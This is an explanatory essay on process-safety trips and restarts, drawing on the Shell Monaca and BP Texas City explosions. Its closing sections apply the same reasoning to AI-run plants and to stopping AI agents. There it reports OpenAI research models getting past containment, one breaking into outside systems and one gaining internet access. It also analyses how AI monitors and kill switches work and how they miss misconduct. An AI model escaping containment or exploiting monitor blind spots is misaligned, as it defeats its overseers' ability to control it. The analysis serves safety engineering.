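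Bureaucracy Times' *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), an unsigned blog post about CSB's final report, gives the most detail on the mistake. Three valves appeared on one screen, with tags that differed only in the last digit (511, 512 and 513). The furnace-side valve was near the top and the tower-side valve near the bottom. When the engineer switched the safety system to its debug mode, the screen refreshed and returned to the top. The engineer then opened the furnace-side valve by mistake. The movement set off an alarm, but operators were expecting an alarm with almost identical text, and they acknowledged it. The tower-side valve later opened as planned, which completed the path from the tower to the furnace.

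Gas flowed back into the firebox and exploded about six minutes after the wrong command. About 290 kg of gas had built up by then, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Links Furnace Explosion to Valve Error and Inadequate Safeguards* (2026), which mistakenly says the furnace was being prepared for maintenance. The explosion broke through a furnace wall and caused an estimated $95 million in damage. Nobody was hurt, although rescuers had to free a contractor from a lift beside the furnace.

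Shell's hazard studies had identified the backflow of cracked gas as a potentially fatal explosion risk, and the company relied on 11 safeguards, all administrative. These safeguards were not independent, because they depended on the same people knowing the rules and recognising the situation. If they had been independent and each failed one time in ten, all 11 would fail together once in 100 billion times. Frazier (2026), in *Inadequate safety and training led to 2025 blast at Shell's ethane cracker*, quotes CSB's finding that employees "had not been adequately trained prior to this incident". Shell also did not regard the job as a startup, so there was no exclusion zone around the furnace. An earlier risk analysis had credited the high-methane alarm and the startup procedure as safeguards, but the alarm was suppressed and the procedure was not in use.

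Bureaucracy Times adds that Shell had done essentially the same operation 19 times without an accident. That is weak evidence of safety, because an operation that fails one time in seven would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 19 times in a row.

ExxonMobil's method of choosing tasks would have included this job whether or not anyone called it a startup, because it could release flammable gas. Asking "Who?" would have led the team to consider the engineer's experience, and looking at the screen would have shown them the similar tags. But a study could have found all this and still resulted in just another procedure. Shell's team had judged additional engineering controls "grossly disproportional to the risk reduction".

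That judgement looks poor even if the accident was very unlucky. If only one return to service in 1,000 ended this way, the expected damage would be $95,000 per return, or about $665,000 a year at seven returns a year, without counting possible deaths. An interlock costing several hundred thousand dollars could pay for itself within a year or so.

Engineered safeguards could have interrupted the sequence at three points during the stepwise start. Selas Linde North America, which licensed the furnace technology, had designed two of them, but Shell had not set them up for removing the double isolation. Shell added the third after the accident.

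| Point in the restart | Engineered safeguard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer commands the furnace-side valve to open | Licensor's key interlock, which enforces the order of the valves | The wrong valve stays shut |
| The tower-side valve is about to open | Shell's new logic, which first checks the furnace-side valve | The tower-side valve stays shut, so gas has no path |
| Gas starts to flow back | Licensor's automatic closure of the furnace-side valve | The flow stops, if the valve closes quickly enough |

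The second is a hold point that the logic solver enforces. It would have worked even though the engineer had chosen the wrong valve and the operators had misread the alarm. The CSB's *Williams Geismar Case Study* (2016) quotes the safety engineer Trevor Kletz on this principle: "accidental operation of a valve should not be allowed to result in explosion".

Shell has also written a step-by-step procedure and moved the task to operations staff, who use a local control panel and no longer need a control engineer to override the safety system. OSHA issued three citations, for weaknesses in the hazard analysis, too little attention to human factors and the lack of clear procedures for returning the valves to normal. It proposed a fine of $26,480, and Marcellus Drilling News' *Shell Cracker Blast* (2026) gives the same figure.

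CSB's investigation page *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) recommends an engineered control against backflow in every mode of furnace operation. The choice of control affects spurious trips. If the check on the tower-side valve wrongly keeps the valve shut, the restart is delayed. If the automatic closure acts by mistake while the furnace is making gas, it blocks the furnace's outlet, and the crew must handle another emergency stop and restart.

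## Texas City, 2005: a restart that went wrong

The explosion at Monaca hurt nobody, but one during a restart at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), which draws on 370 interviews and on data from the control system. As in the overfilling example, feed entered a vessel whose outlet was closed, but this vessel had no SIF to shut off the feed.

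### The tower and its protection

The vessel was a raffinate splitter, a distillation tower 52 metres tall and 3.8 metres wide. Raffinate is the liquid that remains after a refinery has removed aromatic compounds such as benzene. Pumps fed it into the tower near the middle, and a furnace heated the liquid at the bottom. Light raffinate boiled off at the top, and heavy raffinate left the bottom through a control valve. The startup procedure called for about 2 metres of liquid at the base.

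A level transmitter measured this pool only between 1.2 and 2.7 metres above the base. One alarm sounded when the transmitter read 72%, and a separate switch was meant to set off a second alarm at a level equivalent to about 78%. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for years.

Vapour left the top of the tower through a pipe that ran 45 metres down the outside. Three relief valves near the foot of the pipe opened at about 2.8 bar to protect the tower from excess pressure. They discharged into a blowdown drum, which was supposed to collect liquid while vapour escaped through a stack about 35 metres high. The stack released the vapour straight into the air instead of burning it, as a flare would have. The drum and stack together could hold 86,000 litres, about a seventh of the tower's volume.

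### From the first filling to the explosion

The refinery had shut down this section on 21 February for a month of maintenance. At 2:15 a.m. on 23 March, the night crew's lead operator began filling the tower from a small control room near the unit. The first high-level alarm sounded at 3:09. The second alarm did not sound when the level passed its set point, and nobody noticed. The operator stopped filling when the transmitter read 99%. By then the liquid was about 4 metres deep, more than a metre above the top of the transmitter's range.

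The lead operator left at about 5 a.m., an hour early, and did not meet the day crew. The logbook entry read "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with". The day board operator, who controlled the unit from the central control room, took this to mean that only the tower contained liquid. The pipes and heat exchangers were also full, so the tower would not lose liquid to them when circulation began.

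A morning meeting ended with the understanding that the section would not start, because its product storage tanks seemed to be full. Nobody told the operators, and their supervisor announced that the startup would go ahead. The operators then misunderstood each other about where to send the products. The board operator believed no heavy raffinate should go to storage and closed the outlet valve, while the outside operators thought the instruction concerned light raffinate.

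Feed resumed at 9:51 with the outlet shut, and operators lit the first furnace burners four minutes later. The CSB later calculated the true levels.

| Time | True level | Transmitter reading | Level the reading implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 4 m | 99% | 2.7 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 20 m | 93% | 2.6 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 30 m | 88% | 2.6 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 43 m | 80% | 2.4 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 48 m (158 feet) | 78% | 2.4 m (7.9 feet) |

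A short calculation would have exposed the error. The feed rate was 20,000 barrels a day, or about 130 cubic metres an hour, enough to raise the level in a tower of this width by almost 12 metres an hour. A faulty meter showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving through the closed valve, but even with that outflow the level would have risen by more than 9 metres an hour. The control system displayed the flows in and out on separate screens, and BP had not taught operators to compare them.

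At 12:41 p.m. the pressure reached 2.3 bar because the rising liquid was compressing the nitrogen left in the tower. The crew blamed overheating, which had caused high pressure in earlier startups, and opened a vent to the blowdown drum. By then the board operator was also worried that no heavy raffinate was leaving the tower, and began to open the outlet valve. Liquid started to flow out at 12:59, and by 1:04 more was leaving than entering.

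Opening the outlet was the right response, but it made the situation worse at first. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The upper part of the tower heated up quickly, and the liquid expanded and began to boil throughout. At 1:14 liquid spilled over the top into the vapour pipe.

The pressure at the relief valves rose from about 1.4 to 4.4 bar, an increase almost exactly equal to the pressure at the foot of a 45-metre column of this liquid. All three valves opened, and in six minutes they released about 196,000 litres, more than twice what the drum and stack could hold. Some of it ran into the sewer, and some shot out of the stack. The drum's high-level alarm did not sound in time to warn anyone. Operators cut the fuel to the furnace, but nobody stopped the feed.

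The falling liquid broke into droplets and evaporated, forming a flammable cloud. At 1:20 the cloud exploded, probably after reaching a diesel pickup truck idling less than 8 metres from the drum.

### Why the reading fell as the tower filled

The transmitter measured the liquid level indirectly, by weighing a displacer, a solid body hanging in the liquid. Liquid pushes up on a submerged object with a force equal to the weight of the liquid the object displaces, so the displacer seems lighter as the level rises. The transmitter converted this apparent loss of weight into a level reading.

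Once the liquid covers the displacer completely, a further rise in level has no effect on the reading. Only the liquid's density still matters. In the CSB's tests, the fully covered displacer read 100% in a liquid with a density of 705 kg per cubic metre. For other liquids the reading was roughly

reading ≈ 100% × density / 705.

From mid-morning onwards, the transmitter was in effect measuring temperature. Cold raffinate has a density of about 670 kg/m³, which gives a reading of 95%, close to the 97% that the board operator saw when circulation began. At about 150°C the density falls to 550 kg/m³, which gives 78%, the same as the reading just before the overflow.

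The board operator also expected the level to fall, because it usually dropped when the tower warmed up. The second alarm had not sounded, which seemed to confirm that the level was falling. That alarm was set to sound at 78%, but neither the procedure nor the training materials gave this figure, so operators could not easily tell that the alarm had failed.

The instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower handled a different liquid. If technicians had calibrated the transmitter for hot raffinate, its reading would have stayed at 100% instead of falling. Operators still would not have known how high the liquid was, but a falling reading would not have falsely reassured them. A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tower would have been more useful, because the pressure there keeps rising as liquid accumulates. Even if calibrated for a density 20% too high, it would have indicated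 nearly 40 metres of liquid when the true level was 48.

### Safeguards missing from the startup

For two years, BP had required a pre-startup safety review (PSSR) after turnarounds, but the coordinator for this part of the refinery did not know that the policy applied, so nobody carried one out. The policy would have required senior managers to sign off that nonessential workers had left the unit and neighbouring units.

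Operators had already reported that the transmitter and sight glass needed repair, but technicians could not isolate them from the process because the isolation valves leaked. The refinery replaced those valves during the shutdown, which made the repairs possible, but supervisors decided there was too little time and postponed the transmitter repair until after the startup. A valve for venting gas from the tower had also failed to move in tests on 26 February and 22 March.

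Technicians began checking the critical alarms on 22 March, but a supervisor stopped them because the unit was about to start. The supervisor then initialled the checks as complete. A trainee, acting on instructions, initialled the steps that called for adequate staffing and the correction of unsafe conditions. Since the crew signed off checks this way, a PSSR might have become another form to fill in. A PSSR would have helped most if someone from outside the crew had insisted on seeing the alarms work.

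Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had found that incidents were ten times more likely during startups. Its guidelines, which BP kept, called for experienced extra staff. On the day of the accident, one board operator was running three units, and BP estimated that routine work alone on those units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. The supervisor who knew the unit being restarted left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and nobody with similar experience took over. Two experienced technicians were working on another unit. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, sleeping five to six hours a night, and the CSB concluded that fatigue probably contributed to the accident.

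All 15 people who died were contractors in or near office trailers, the closest of which was 37 metres from the blowdown drum. They were supporting maintenance on other units and had no part in the startup. BP had reviewed the location of only one of the ten trailers. The review team correctly noted that it was close enough to process units to need a special analysis, but none of them knew how to do one. They attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Moving the trailers would probably have saved most of the people who died, although it would not have prevented the overflow.

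### How earlier startups had departed from the procedure

Operators had also departed from the procedure in earlier startups. The CSB examined computer records of 19 startups of the tower from April 2000 to the day of the accident. In 15 of them, operators filled the tower beyond the transmitter's range, and in 8 the level stayed there for more than an hour. The pressure exceeded its alarm limit in 14. Both level and pressure stayed within limits in only one startup.

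Operators kept the level high because it tended to swing widely during a startup, and if the tower ran empty, liquid would stop flowing through the furnace. The low flow would then trip the furnace, shutting off its fuel to protect the tubes from overheating and ending the startup. Operators also often controlled the outlet valve by hand, although the procedure called for automatic control at 50%.

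Nobody had taught the operators that too much liquid was also dangerous. BP's safe operating limits for the tower did not include a maximum liquid level. The high-level alarm went off 65 times in the 19 startups and stayed on for more than 50 hours in total, compared with about 5 hours for the low-level alarm. When an alarm is on during nearly every startup, operators have little reason to think that it signals a problem.

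Managers had access to these records but did not review them. The procedure did not explain how to handle the swings in level, and it did not cover a startup that one crew began and another finished. Operators could mark any step "not applicable" and continue without a hazard review. None of the earlier startups had ended in an explosion, so the method probably seemed safe, but each had relied on someone opening the outlet in time.

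### The trip the tower did not have

The low-flow trip protected the furnace, and the relief valves protected the tower from bursting, but no automatic system stopped the feed when the liquid level got too high. The CSB lists this among the root causes and states that automatic controls "would have prevented the unsafe level". The CSB suggests reducing and then stopping the feed as the level rises, and shutting off the heat to the bottom of the tower.

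At the feed rate used that day, the cold tower would have taken about four hours to fill from the top of the transmitter's range. A slow valve, or a person with a reliable reading, would have been fast enough.

The choice of sensor would have mattered much more. A trip connected to the second alarm's switch would have failed, because the switch had worn, misaligned parts. Operators had reported it faulty several times in the previous two years, and maintenance staff had closed work orders without completing the repairs. A trip connected to the miscalibrated transmitter would have worked, because the transmitter's reading passed every likely trip point during the night. A trip set at 72% would also have kept the feed shut all morning, since the reading never fell below 78%.

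But a trip at 72% would have interrupted most of the earlier startups. The level went above that point more than three times per startup on average, so operators would have had a strong incentive to bypass the trip, as they did at Bayer. The refinery would have needed to reduce the swings, or to measure the level over a longer range and set the trip above the highest normal swing. A trip at 6 metres would still have left more than three hours before the cold tower filled.

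Earlier accidents had shown the need for such a trip. In 1994, operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, pumped liquid into a distillation tower for several hours with its outlet shut, which led to an explosion. HSE recommended an automatic shutoff of the feed. In the same year, another tower in the Texas City unit overfilled and released a large vapour cloud, which did not ignite. Three hazard studies of the unit, in 1993, 1998 and 2003, failed to identify the consequences of overfilling the splitter. A separate review dismissed the possibility of overfilling because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm, but the refinery did not classify either as safety-critical, so their maintenance suffered.

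### What the accident proves

The Texas City accident shows how dangerous a restart can be. But the unit had been shut down for planned maintenance, not by a spurious trip, so preventing spurious trips would not have prevented the accident.

The case is stronger evidence for adding a reliable trip. If the tower would overflow catastrophically once in 50 years without one, a SIF with a PFD of 0.01 would prevent almost 0.02 accidents a year. If p, the chance that a stop and restart causes such an accident, were 1 in 1,000, the SIF would have to trip spuriously about 20 times a year to cause as many accidents as it prevented.

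One of the 19 startups ended in disaster, but 1 in 19 is far too high an estimate of p for restarts in general, because investigators studied this tower only after it had caused an accident. The estimate would not apply to the same tower with a working high-level trip either, because a SIF that operates during startup makes restarts safer, including those that follow its own spurious trips. The earlier risk formula treats p as fixed, so it can understate the benefit of adding such a SIF.

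Operators overfilled the tower partly to avoid a low-flow trip that would have been justified. Pressure to reduce trips could encourage operators elsewhere to do the same. A plant should therefore look at how operators avoid trips as well as how often trips occur. At Texas City, the level records would have revealed the overfilling years earlier.

### BP's explanation and the CSB's

BP's first account, the interim version of its *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005), came out in May and concentrated on the people running the unit. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP blames personnel mistakes for refinery explosion* (2005), the company's team concluded that the explosion would not have happened if supervision had been better, or if operators had followed the procedure or corrected the problem earlier. The team also acknowledged that the trailers had increased the number of deaths and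 that a flare would have reduced the severity. Ross Pillari, president of BP Products North America, called the mistakes "surprising and deeply disturbing".

BP was right that following the procedure would have prevented the overflow. With the level controller in automatic mode and set to 50%, the outlet valve would have opened because the transmitter read 97%. Once the level was back in range, the wrong calibration would hardly have mattered, because with hot raffinate a reading of 50% would have meant a pool only about 20 centimetres deeper than intended.

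But the mistakes should not have surprised BP, whose computers had recorded similar ones in most of the earlier startups. In October, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board said that the tower should not have been started with its known faults (*CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident*, 2005). BP's final report, released in December, still named the failure to follow procedures as a critical factor (EHS Today, *BP*, 2005), but it also identified underlying system causes (Oil & Gas Journal, *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, 2006).

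The CSB attributed the disaster to failings at every level of BP. The company had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% in 1999. By 2004 the training department serving Texas City had shrunk from 28 people to 8, and the refinery had no simulators for this unit's operators to practise on. Managers tracked injuries to individual workers, and the site looked good on that measure, although 23 people had died there in the previous 30 years. In 2002, engineers proposed connecting the blowdown system to a flare, but the refinery chose a cheaper option.

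A second board operator, which staffing reviews had recommended for startups, might well have noticed that no liquid was leaving the tower. It is harder to show that a larger budget would have led to a working alarm switch, since the maintenance system also allowed staff to close jobs that nobody had finished. But the CSB's explanation is more useful for prevention than BP's first one, because a replacement crew would have had the same procedure, the same faulty instruments and the same reasons to overfill the tower.

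BP had a similar incident nine months later at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana. During a startup on 13 December 2005, a newly installed level transmitter failed, and a distillation tower then overfilled while its outlet was closed. Liquid reached the fuel gas system, and flames shot out of two furnaces. BP's investigators recommended adding another level indicator and repairing two pressure indicators.

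### Changes to rules and practice

OSHA found 301 wilful violations, and BP paid a fine of more than $21 million, the largest in the agency's history at the time. In 1992 OSHA had cited a similar blowdown drum at the refinery as unsafe, but it withdrew the citation in a settlement after Amoco argued that the design met industry standards.

BP banned occupied trailers within about 150 metres of blowdown stacks and flares. It also promised to eliminate blowdown systems that released flammable material into the air at its five US refineries. Of the 22 blowdown systems at those refineries, 17 handled flammable material.

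The CSB found that guidance from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes the industry's standards, set no minimum distance between buildings and process units. API agreed to write new guidance on trailers and published it in 2007. The CSB also found that API's guide to pressure relief listed 16 causes of excess pressure but did not cover overfilling, and it asked API to revise the guide's advice on blowdown drums. In 2010, API published standards on measuring process safety and preventing worker fatigue in response to other CSB recommendations.

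The CSB asked OSHA to inspect high-risk sites more thoroughly, and OSHA began a national inspection programme for refineries in 2007. The CSB also wanted the process safety rule to require a hazard review before mergers, staff cuts and budget changes that could affect safety.

These measures dealt mainly with where people worked, how companies managed safety and where released material went. In its final report, the CSB asked only the Texas City refinery to fit its distillation towers with automatic controls against overfilling.

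## Applying the same reasoning to emergency stops of AI-run operations

An AI controller running the Texas City tower from the same level transmitter would have received the same falling readings as the board operator. A good controller might have compared the flows in and out and stopped the feed, but the tower would still have needed a separate trip in case the controller didn't.

If a plant uses AI in place of ordinary control, the hazards are still hot liquid and flammable gas, and the methods of trip design apply almost unchanged. An operation may also consist of AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model and software tools to carry out long tasks such as writing code or making payments. The IEC committees did not write their standards for agents, so applying the same questions to agents is inference, even where the facts about them come from their developers.

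### A distillation column under AI control

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has used AI control for several years. Yokogawa, a maker of control equipment, announced that its AI had run the plant for 35 consecutive days (Yokogawa, 2022). After a field test of almost a year, Yokogawa and the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, agreed to adopt the system officially (Yokogawa, 2023). The system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the highest score from the results of those it takes.

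The system controls one distillation column, not a whole plant. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* explains that the process purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and that changes in temperature, feed or heat affect quality and energy use. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *The impact of AI on industry* (2023), existing automation could not handle these operations. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says the AI is still in use and saves energy while keeping the product within specification.

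Yokogawa sells the system and sponsored the Control Global article. These accounts are reasonable evidence that AI can run a difficult column for years, but energy savings and product quality do not measure safety. Even after four years without a dangerous condition, the true rate could still be one every 16 months.

### Keeping the safety system apart from the AI

In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from the US and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on using AI in the computers that control physical equipment. It warns that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". LLMs can invent plausible but false data, and their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input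 may produce different outputs. This matters for emergency stops because a technician who tests a trip once a year relies on it to respond the same way the next day.

The warning covers only some kinds of AI. CISA's definition of AI is broad enough to include conventional automation logic and some safety instrumented systems. The guidance also lists small, pre-trained models in local controllers as a possible way to help keep equipment in a known safe state. A 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, TR 5469, deals separately with AI inside a safety function and with conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. The second arrangement is much easier to justify with the methods plants already use.

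With 2oo3 transmitters and two valves, the level function had a PFD of 0.0075, so with one demand in ten years the vessel would overflow about once in 1,300 years. If an AI controller let the level rise dangerously once a year, the vessel would overflow about once in 130 years, even though the SIS worked as before. A plant that hands control to an AI should therefore recheck the demand rate in its safety specification. It should also keep the SIS independent of the AI, because overflows could be far more frequent still if the two shared transmitters or the AI could change the SIS's settings.

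An AI trained to maximise output could also learn the habit of the Texas City operators, who overfilled the tower partly to avoid a low-flow trip. This could happen if training penalised every trip but not running close to another limit. Engineers can look for this habit in the plant's records, but the SIS has to work whether or not they find it.

An AI that can request trips but never block them would lower the PFD if it caught anything the transmitters missed, but its false trips would add hazardous restarts. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators. If the AI tripped the feed falsely once a month and one restart in 4,000 caused a severe accident, those restarts would cause 0.003 severe accidents a year, four times as many as the level function would let through by missing demands. An AI with that record should raise an alarm for an operator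 to check and leave the trip to the SIS.

### Switching off the AI but not the plant

CISA recommends failsafe mechanisms that return AI-run processes to traditional automation or manual control. Operators therefore need a way to switch off the AI without shutting down the plant. If they could remove a faulty AI only by tripping the plant, each AI fault would lead to a restart that the process did not require.

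The replacement has to take over a process that is already running. Suppose the AI holds the vessel's outlet valve 47% open, while the old level controller, left running in the background, has calculated 60%. If it takes over at 60%, the valve jumps and the level starts to swing. Control engineers avoid this by making the standby controller's output follow the valve's actual position until the transfer.

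The AI may also have brought the process to a point that the replacement cannot hold. If the feed trips when the level reaches 90%, an AI with precise control may be able to run at 85%. The old controller lets the level vary by 10 percentage points either way, so switching off the AI could cause a trip. Limiting the AI to levels that the old controller can manage would avoid that trip but give up some of the AI's advantage.

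At Yokkaichi, conventional automation could not control the column, so the alternative to the AI is presumably an operator. CISA notes that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. If a plant has five crews and the AI fails once a year, each crew runs the column by hand about once every five years. Operators could practise by switching the AI off on a quiet day with experienced staff present, which is safer than learning during an upset. They should not need to ask the supplier first, and CISA advises owners to specify when they can disable AI features themselves.

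CISA advises limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because AI may respond too slowly for some equipment. A person who has watched an AI run a column for months may also be slow to notice a problem. Neither could replace a safety instrumented system (SIS) that closes a valve in 5 seconds.

### Stopping AI agents

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has described several stops of its own agents in unusual detail. In July 2026 one of its research models got past controls intended to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined each workload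 before letting it resume. A significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August.

A second incident began on 20 September, when an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

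OpenAI has since announced a faster way to carry out a stop. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. A monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions. It works even if researchers have not built an off switch into their own programs.

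In SIF terms, the monitor is the sensor, Control Room is the logic solver and the refusal is the closing valve. All three have to finish in time. In September, detection and checking took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes. A final step of 35 seconds would have been less than 1% of the total. An agent that takes one action every 10 seconds could take about 1,000 actions in that time, but only three or four in 35 seconds.

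Under OpenAI's August rules, staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September job ran for much longer, so staff missed this deadline unless the alert had a lower priority or they at first judged it harmless.

Control Room also resembles a de-energise-to-trip design. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. A hidden fault is therefore less likely to leave the agents running without an off switch. But one fault in Control Room can stop every research job on OpenAI's most advanced models at once.

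### Missed stops and needless stops

A monitor for thousands of agents can raise many false alarms even if it is rarely wrong. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. If each agent took 100 actions an hour and a monitor wrongly flagged one action in a million, there would be one false alarm an hour on average. A team that stopped all the agents each time would get little done.

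In OpenAI's monitoring, detectors inspect the model's internal activity throughout its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and available reasoning. If both stages must agree before anyone acts, they work like a 2oo2 pair, with fewer false alarms but more misses than a single stage. Two independent stages that each catch 95% of problems would both catch only about 90%.

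By contrast, the rule on unresolved alerts treats doubt as a reason to stop, which is probably sensible for research. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays" from its stronger security requirements, and estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. Its August account mentions no damage from the stop itself. If a needless stop wastes only time and money, a company can accept many of them to avoid one break-in.

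The balance changes when other people depend on the agents' work. There seems to be no record for AI agents comparable to the insurers' 100 large losses, and the OpenAI incidents concern what agents did before someone stopped them. We therefore have no good estimate of how often stopping and restarting such an operation would cause serious harm.

### What the agents leave half-finished

A research job in a sealed environment has a simple safe state, in which the model produces no more output and engineers keep a saved copy. OpenAI's staff also use models outside that environment before public release, with access to the company's source code, internal messages and infrastructure. An agent stopped there could leave a program half rewritten. Blocking further output prevents the agent's next action, but it does not undo the previous one and may not stop a program the agent has already started.

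Suppose 10,000 AI agents pay suppliers, each payment takes 100 seconds, and for 2 of those seconds the agent has sent the money but not recorded it. A sudden stop would leave about 200 payments sent but not recorded. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take one person 50 hours. If staff restarted the agents without checking, the agents might pay those suppliers twice.

The designers can prevent most of this by giving each payment a unique number and having the bank reject any number it has already received. They can also provide a staged stop, which would suit a minor fault, in which agents finish their current payment but do not begin another. If the agents might be sending money to the wrong people, staff need the immediate stop and have to accept the checking afterwards.

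Agents that run a hospital's appointments or balance an electricity supplier's purchases need something to take over when they are stopped, just as a hot reactor still needs its cooling pump after a shutdown. People may not be able to do the work alone. The 10,000 payment agents complete 360,000 payments an hour. If one person can make 20 an hour, the company would need 18,000 people to replace the agents, but only 180 to make the most urgent 1% of payments. It has to identify those payments before the stop and give the 180 people access to the accounts that the agents normally use.

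### Who approves the restart

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after testing the repairs. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. 日本時事新聞 reports that it also added blocks in two independent layers. An internal safety group may review decisions on training and release, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

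In August the company had started up in steps, though it did not use that term. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller runs and looked at how the models behaved. It also prioritized safety research when moving workloads to more secure environments. Both choices limit the damage a mistake early in a restart can do.

Deciding when to resume is harder without an agreed standard. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes a literature search that found no solid framework for the conditions a company must meet before resuming. Companies often speak of reducing risk to "an acceptable level", which the post calls tautological. The closest proposal it found, by Alaga and Schuett, sets a higher bar for resuming than for stopping but does not define adequate safeguards for each capability.

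Like an AI-run operation, a vessel can have one threshold for stopping and another for restarting. If the trip stops the feed when the level reaches 90% and operators may reopen it at 89%, the plant could stop and start repeatedly. Requiring the level to fall to 70% first prevents this, but only because a transmitter can measure the level. For AI agents, people still have to judge whether the conditions for a restart have been met.

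OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes structured safety documentation before the company continues any training run that uses reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. OpenAI's goal is to work towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those in other safety-critical industries. It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

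A shorter review, modelled on the PSSR, could already cover the practical questions: whether the team has found the cause, whether the agents have lost any access they wrongly gained, whether staff have dealt with the half-finished work, and whether the monitors catch a test case. Engineers can also test the restart on a copy of the system in a sealed environment, which they cannot do with a refinery. But just as reopening the feed does not clear a blocked outlet, restoring a model from a saved copy may not remove the flaw that led to the stop.

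The person who signs off on a restart should not be the one under pressure to resume. Outside reviewers can help if they can check the repairs. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reported in October that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

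### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers estimate a valve's PFD from records of many similar valves. An AI monitor may be in use for only a few months before its developer replaces it or gives it a more capable model to watch, and the old failure rate may not apply to the new combination. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one problem in 100, testers need about 300 test cases without a miss. To show fewer than one in 1,000, they need about 3,000. The result holds only if the test cases resemble the problems that occur in use.

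The PFD formula also assumes that equipment starts in working order and fails at a random time. A flaw in an AI monitor may be there from the first day and cause it to miss the same behaviour every time. Repeating the same test more often lowers the PFD of a valve, but it would not reveal such a flaw. OpenAI's continual attempts to break its own containment are more useful because they vary, but they reveal only the weaknesses that the testing agents can find.

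An AI model's behaviour may depend on what its monitors can detect, for instance if training penalises only detected misconduct, whereas the liquid level in a vessel is no more likely to rise when a transmitter sticks. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of the kinds of misconduct known to its designers. If half of all real misconduct falls within the remaining 1%, the monitor's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is at least 0.5 instead of 0.01. The startup bypass had the same problem on a smaller scale, because demands were more frequent while the trip was off.

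Adding more monitors may not help much if they are built on similar models, because they may have learned from the same data and misjudge the same cases. The three level transmitters can stand in for three such monitors. Raising the common-cause fraction from 5% to 50% raises the PFD of the 2oo3 group from about 0.0007 to 0.0047, compared with 0.0088 for a single transmitter. The group would then miss more than half as many demands as a single transmitter and cause about ten times as many spurious trips as it did at 5%. The 50% is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured this fraction for AI monitors.

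A different kind of protection is less likely to fail for the same reason. A bank can refuse payments above a fixed daily total, and a network with no internet connection blocks internet requests whatever the agent's purpose. Such limits can still fail, as OpenAI's two incidents show, and a payment cap does not stop harmful payments below it. But engineers can test these limits without predicting how a model will judge an unfamiliar case.
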